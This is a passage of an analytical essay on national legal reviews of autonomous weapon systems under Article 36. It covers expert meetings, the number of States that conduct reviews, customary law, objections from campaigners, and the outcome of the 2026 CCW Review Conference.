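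Vestner and Borgesano think reviewers of AI can learn from cyber practice. Armed forces usually tailor a cyber tool to a particular operation or target and may have to modify it often, even during hostilities. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study by international lawyers of how the law applies to cyber operations, therefore distinguishes "significant changes", which require a new review, from "minor changes", which do not alter operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano would use the same standard for AI, though they admit the boundary is hard to draw. They also say that a review by the military lawyers advising on a specific operation may be enough for a cyber tool. According to Buchan, most of the *Manual*'s experts took a similar view.

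The comparison with cyber tools helps with timing but is weaker on who should do the review. A lawyer who clears a cyber tool built for one enemy server knows the target and can ask the programmer what a changed line of code does, but a lawyer who clears a retrained classifier doesn't know which vessels it will meet, and the engineer may be unable to explain what retraining changed. Germany's practice of reviewing cyber tools alongside operational planning would therefore suit an autonomous weapon system on a short mission against known targets much better than one on a long patrol.

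### Expert meetings and manufacturers' data

Jevglevskaja has also worked on these questions with colleagues through a series of expert meetings that Australia convened. The University of Queensland's *Research Papers* page lists her as an author of the reports on the Sydney meetings of March 2023 and April 2024. Her listed co-authors are Goussac, Liivoja and Sanders on both reports, joined by Renato Wolf on the second. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on a third meeting, held in Geneva in March 2025, and covers national practice and work by the ICRC, civil society and academics. Its public record includes UNSW Sydney among the institutions, but that does not establish that Jevglevskaja was an author.

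The first meeting began with 18 points drawn from a decade of State submissions to the GGE and ended with 30 "Elements of Possible Good Practice", as Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski describe in the Lieber Institute's *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (2024). The meeting treated the central questions about updates as open, listing among its key challenges the boundary between legal review and operational advice and the kind of modification that requires a new review.

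The 2023 report's most useful suggestion on updates is that reviewers pass on the conditions for which they approved a system. In a passage that Buchan quotes, the report records that several participants wanted users and their legal advisers to understand these conditions, including the operational conditions, command arrangements and expected threat, along with any restrictions. Participants thought this would help people recognise when a system needs a further review and when operational legal advice is enough. For example, an adviser who knows that testers used only North Sea trawlers can at least see that deploying the system among dhows raises a new question.

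Experts from eight States attended the 2024 meeting, according to the summary that the blog barnoldlaw reproduced in *Weapons* (2024). Its themes included the security of AWS and the role of industry. In their 2025 Lieber Institute post, Goussac and Liivoja quote the 2024 report's point that a manufacturer may have extensive performance data that could be used in a legal review. They also found contractual and proprietary barriers to sharing this data, and urge States to plan whether and how to use it.

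Their post previews *Good Practices in the Legal Review of Weapons*, which they wrote with Copeland, Jevglevskaja, Sanders and Wolf. In August 2025 they described it as forthcoming, but they did not mention it when they returned to the subject in July 2026. In the preview, they recommend fitting legal reviews carefully into fast, iterative procurement. They also say that if the normal use of a system is found to be unlawful, that finding should override any advice in favour of using it. The preview sets no error rate that a system must meet and no threshold for repeating a review.

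Sari and Evans point out that the law of armed conflict does not oblige companies to make compliant products, so a ministry may have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. They criticise the British defence ministry's main document on military AI for devoting almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law, and for not mentioning legal questions in its passages on assurance. They want the ministry to set out detailed legal expectations and to engage with companies early. For a learning system, those expectations should include access to the test data, information about where the training data came from, and notice of every update before it is installed. A ministry can demand these most easily before it signs the contract.

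## Whether legal review can secure human control

Some governments see legal reviews as an answer to the fear that people will lose control of autonomous weapon systems. At a UN meeting in 2015, the United Kingdom called the Article 36 review a process "developed exactly for situations like the one we are now facing". Stated in full, the British position would be that national reviews under existing law can keep autonomous weapons under adequate human control, so States do not need a new treaty. The campaign group Article 36 quoted the British statement in an April 2016 briefing paper and rejected it.

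In the introduction to her book, Jevglevskaja calls conscientious implementation of Article 36 "an essential safeguard" for compliance with the law of armed conflict. She also thought States were unlikely to adopt special rules on AWS soon, which in her view made rigorous reviews more important. She does not argue in the introduction or in her 2024 post that reviews are sufficient or that a treaty would be unnecessary.

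Her open writings on legal review do not directly address "meaningful human control", the proposed requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a weapon's use of force. She writes about whether the operator can use a system lawfully, and about restrictions such as mandatory human intervention. How close this comes to meaningful human control depends on what the phrase means, and States have not agreed on that. The 2016 briefing paper lists four proposed elements:

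- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the technology, the outcome sought and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene
- accountability to a certain standard

A reviewer who follows Jevglevskaja's approach can contribute to most of these through test results, written conditions for the commander and requirements for human approval. Deciding how much human control is enough is difficult. For example, if an officer has eight seconds to veto each attack that a patrol vessel proposes, testers can measure how often officers catch a mistake in that time, but Article 36 does not set a minimum rate.

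### How many States review

Reviews can control only the weapons that States review. In 2006, the ICRC reported that nine States had confirmed having a review mechanism: Australia, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Jevglevskaja adds Austria, Canada, New Zealand and Switzerland, where she interviewed the reviewing authorities. She also counts Argentina, Denmark and Mexico, which said in talks on unexploded munitions that they respect Article 36, and Russia, Italy and Finland, which said the same in the talks on AWS. With Israel, she names twenty States, and she puts the total at "at least twenty".

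The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, so her list contains 18 parties, about a tenth of the 174. In her 2024 Lieber Institute post, she writes that "about 20" of the 174 parties conduct reviews, and that the United States, Israel and Türkiye do so as non-parties. It is unclear whether the 20 include those three. Buchan cites fewer than 20 countries worldwide and names only the United States and Israel among the non-parties. In 2016, the campaign group Article 36 put the number at fewer than 30.

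Some of the difference probably comes from what people count. A standing office with lawyers and files is much better evidence of reviews than a diplomat's statement that the government complies, and Jevglevskaja's twenty include both. But even thirty states would be a small minority. Jevglevskaja attended the GGE's March 2019 session and writes that delegates mentioned Article 36 so often that a lay participant might have thought most of their governments conducted reviews conscientiously.

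Which States review autonomous weapons matters more than how many do, because a country that will never own such a weapon does little harm by lacking a procedure to review one. Jevglevskaja's list includes several large arms producers, which is somewhat reassuring. But it does not include China, a party to the Protocol that has doubted the usefulness of reviews for autonomous weapons, or India, a non-party that has been sceptical of reviews in general.

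### Whether customary law binds the others

When Jevglevskaja wrote her book, 22 States had not joined the Protocol, including the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran and Türkiye. They would still have to review their weapons if customary law required it. In a 2018 article, she examined whether customary law imposes the full duty in Article 36, which begins at the earliest stage of acquiring a weapon, or a narrower duty to review a weapon before fielding it. Establishing either duty requires evidence that States follow the practice extensively and almost uniformly, and that they do so because they believe the law requires it. She concluded that the evidence supported neither.

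*Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023), a Lieber Institute post, cites two sources that disagree with Jevglevskaja. William Boothby and the *Air and Missile Warfare Manual* both suggest that customary law includes a review duty, though one narrower than Article 36. The post also quotes the United States, which agrees with Jevglevskaja. It considers reviews "a best practice" but does not think customary law requires them.

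Buchan also considers whether wide treaty membership could establish a customary duty. International courts have sometimes inferred custom this way, and more than 170 States have joined Additional Protocol I. But he sees two problems with applying this to Article 36. Most parties probably do not comply with it, and the practice of non-parties carries particular weight. The United States says it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Israel calls reviews "the best instrument" for ensuring that a State uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not call them a customary obligation.

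On this evidence, Jevglevskaja's conclusion seems right. Only about a tenth of the treaty's parties visibly follow the practice, so it is far from uniform, and the best-known reviewing state outside the treaty denies that customary law requires it to conduct reviews.

Buchan nevertheless thinks that the duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to ensure respect for the law requires every State to review weapons before fielding them. The ICRC took a similar view in 2019. Goussac and Liivoja explain this as a matter of due diligence, because a State that fields a military AI capability without assessing whether its forces can use it lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations.

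This is a good argument for some kind of check, and it doesn't depend on how many States conduct reviews. But such a general duty is easier to dispute in a particular case. A government could say it met the duty by training its operators and issuing careful rules of engagement, and Article 1 doesn't mention weapons reviews.

### The argument about humanitarian benefits

Jevglevskaja and Rain Liivoja have also written about the treaty debate. In *Balancing the lopsided debate on autonomous weapon systems*, they make an argument they first published in 2019, that the GGE has discussed the risks of these weapons in detail and their benefits hardly at all. Its reports list harm to civilians and combatants, a lower threshold for using force, and hacking. Yet autonomous functions may also make a weapon more accurate in some contexts, or make a munition destroy itself so that it cannot hurt someone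 later. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja think many people avoid discussing such benefits because they fear it would legitimise the weapons and get in the way of a ban.

They say the risks still need careful assessment, and they do not argue against all new rules. They want regulators to weigh the risks against the benefits, which they say might sometimes be great enough to make using an autonomous weapon "legally or ethically obligatory".

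Their argument works well against a complete ban. A ship's automatic gun may shoot down an incoming missile faster than any sailor could react, and on the open sea it may endanger no civilians. Banning it would cost lives. However, many supporters of new rules are not asking for a complete ban. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, published in June 2026, proposes prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricting the others by type of target, area, duration and scale of use. Those rules could allow the ship's gun. They could also allow self-destruction, because a munition that destroys itself is not choosing a target.

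The ICRC also disputes the claim that new weapons will be more humane, saying that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation" rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a reason to distrust promises about precision, but it does not show what effect autonomy had. An army with more accurate weapons can still kill more civilians if it attacks more often or accepts more civilian deaths in each attack.

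Both sides cite the ban on blinding lasers, which States agreed before such weapons were in widespread use. The ICRC treats it as proof that early prohibition works. Jevglevskaja and Liivoja reply that early evidence of what lasers did on the battlefield allowed reliable predictions, while much of the discussion of AWS concerned weapons that did not yet exist. That reply was stronger in 2019 than it is now, because the ICRC (2026) reports that armed forces already use AWS against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. But this experience comes mostly from the uses that worry critics least, so it gives little indication of how a system that searches for human targets in a town would perform.

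A reviewer can make very little use of any of these arguments, because a review concerns only legality. The reviewer cannot approve an unlawful weapon because it might save lives overall, or reject a lawful one because the world would be better without it. If States want to weigh benefits against risks, as Jevglevskaja and Liivoja recommend, they have to do so outside the legal review.

### Objections to relying on national reviews

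In its 2016 paper, the campaign group Article 36 first objects that only the State considering an autonomous weapon would review it, although the effects would reach far beyond that State. Other governments would have no formal way to comment and might never know about the review. The group also says that the review may start after ministers have chosen to buy the weapon, and that each approval can make the next one easier.

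Its second concern is secrecy. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them. The group finds no evidence that reviews have ever stopped a problematic weapon, but a design that lawyers rejected early on would probably leave no public trace. A government that keeps its reviews secret also cannot show that they work.

Goussac and Liivoja think limited openness about legal reviews would help. Military AI has no international verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so they regard national reviews as the main way for States to show that they can use it lawfully. They accept that States have good reasons to protect the results and technical details. A State could still disclose how it conducts reviews, when in a system's life it does so, and which standards it applies. Other governments would then know that reviewers had asked the right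 questions but not whether the answers were good, so the reassurance would be modest.

Standards also vary between States. According to the campaign group, some States consider human rights law or likely changes in the law, and others do not. Known review teams are usually small and consist mostly of lawyers, who may lack the technical knowledge needed to review these systems. Sharing good practices, as Jevglevskaja and her colleagues have tried to do, may reduce the differences. The campaign group objects that States would not be obliged to follow such practices and that each would still decide for itself which weapons to accept.

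The last objection is the most serious because better procedures cannot remove it. The group argues that international law has no clear rule on how much human control a weapon needs, so reviewers have no shared basis for judging it. In 2015, the ICRC likewise told States that they could not leave fundamental questions about the human role in the use of force "solely" to national reviews. In their July 2026 post, Goussac and Liivoja also call legal reviews "essential but insufficient", partly because reviews apply existing law. They cannot create new standards, and they do not lead States to interpret existing ones in the same way.

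A defender of reviews could answer that existing law already implies a standard, namely that people must keep whatever control they need to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions. Copeland's functional review derives the necessary control from those rules. This is a good answer on legal compliance, but two competent reviewers could apply the same rules to the officer with eight seconds to veto an attack, and one might accept the arrangement while the other demanded a minute. No one has the authority to settle the difference. The ethical objection to delegating life-and-death decisions to machines would also remain, even if the machine never broke a rule.

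### What Jevglevskaja can say in reply

Jevglevskaja acknowledges that reviews are hard to organise even for simple weapons, because several departments have to cooperate and the military rotates its staff so often that knowledge gets lost. But in her Lieber Institute post she insists that States able to develop or purchase autonomous weapons "should equally have the means to appropriately review" them. She urges parties without a review mechanism to set one up without further delay.

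This standard of responsibility is fair, and a State that cannot check a weapon should not buy it. But States that build weapons can meet the standard more easily than those that buy them. A State that designs an autonomous drone employs the engineers and owns the test data. A small State that buys ten of the drones may have neither, and would then depend on the seller for data because repeating thousands of trials could cost more than the drones. Such States could share laboratories or test results, which would reduce the cost without transferring legal responsibility.

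Jevglevskaja also argues in her book that the law will change only if States see a need for it, and that without thorough reviews they might not notice the need. On this view, reviews help to prepare new rules. Goussac and Liivoja also think that reviews produce the practical experience that an informed policy debate requires. Secrecy again weakens the argument. If a reviewer finds that no amount of testing makes a certain kind of weapon predictable, this helps other States only if the government shares the finding. In 2015 the ICRC encouraged States to share their experience of reviewing existing autonomous systems, but the campaign group found that they mostly talked about procedures and capacity.

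The group also fears that work on reviews will use up time and money that States should spend on a treaty. This seems overstated, since the same reviewers would have to apply the treaty. Goussac and Liivoja make that point about any rules States may agree on. The group accepts that clear international rules would make national reviews more consistent, and it supports improving reviews for all weapons. It mainly objects to governments offering reviews as a substitute for negotiation.

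### What new rules would add

The GGE's draft report of July 2026 shows fairly concretely what a treaty might contain. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft prohibited the use of lethal AWS if users cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law requires. It also required human judgement and control, testing in realistic and variable environments, and adequately predictable and reliable functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

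A conscientious reviewer could apply most of this already. The ICRC says the prohibition on unpredictable effects reflects the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The main benefit of a treaty would be that every party would have to apply the same wording.

Two provisions that the ICRC wanted to add would change more. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person's presence can trigger, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, including against wounded or surrendering soldiers. The other would limit autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes it that afternoon, while a tank is much less likely to change in that way.

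A national reviewer could impose both limits today as conditions of approval. But reviewers in two States could disagree about an autonomous gun meant to guard a remote desert outpost where no civilians are expected. One might approve it only for that site, while the other might reject it because it cannot recognise a surrender. Article 36 allows each State to act on its own reviewer's answer, whereas the ICRC's rule would require both to reject the gun.

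### The 2026 Review Conference

States had a chance to begin negotiating such rules in November 2026, at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which the GGE meets. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiations. By the middle of that week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 governments in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But CCW decisions require consensus, so one State can block an agreement.

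The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. States agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut back overnight. At about two in the morning, it still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The remaining mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with its legal status unsettled. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and regards the result as a failure. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called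 it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

Jevglevskaja's forecast that special rules were unlikely soon has therefore held for five years and may hold for at least two more. This strengthens her practical case for reviews, because they remain the main legal check that a State applies to a new autonomous weapon before using it. It does not make reviews sufficient, and the 98 governments evidently do not consider them sufficient.

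Those governments have another option within the CCW. Stop Killer Robots (2026) points to Article 8 of the convention, under which a State can propose a new protocol in writing. If at least 65 parties, a majority, agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all States. Ninety-eight governments would be more than enough, but supporting a treaty in a speech is easier than voting for a conference that Russia and the United States oppose. Any resulting protocol would bind only the States that joined it. The others would still use their own reviews, if they conduct any, to decide how much human control their weapons need.
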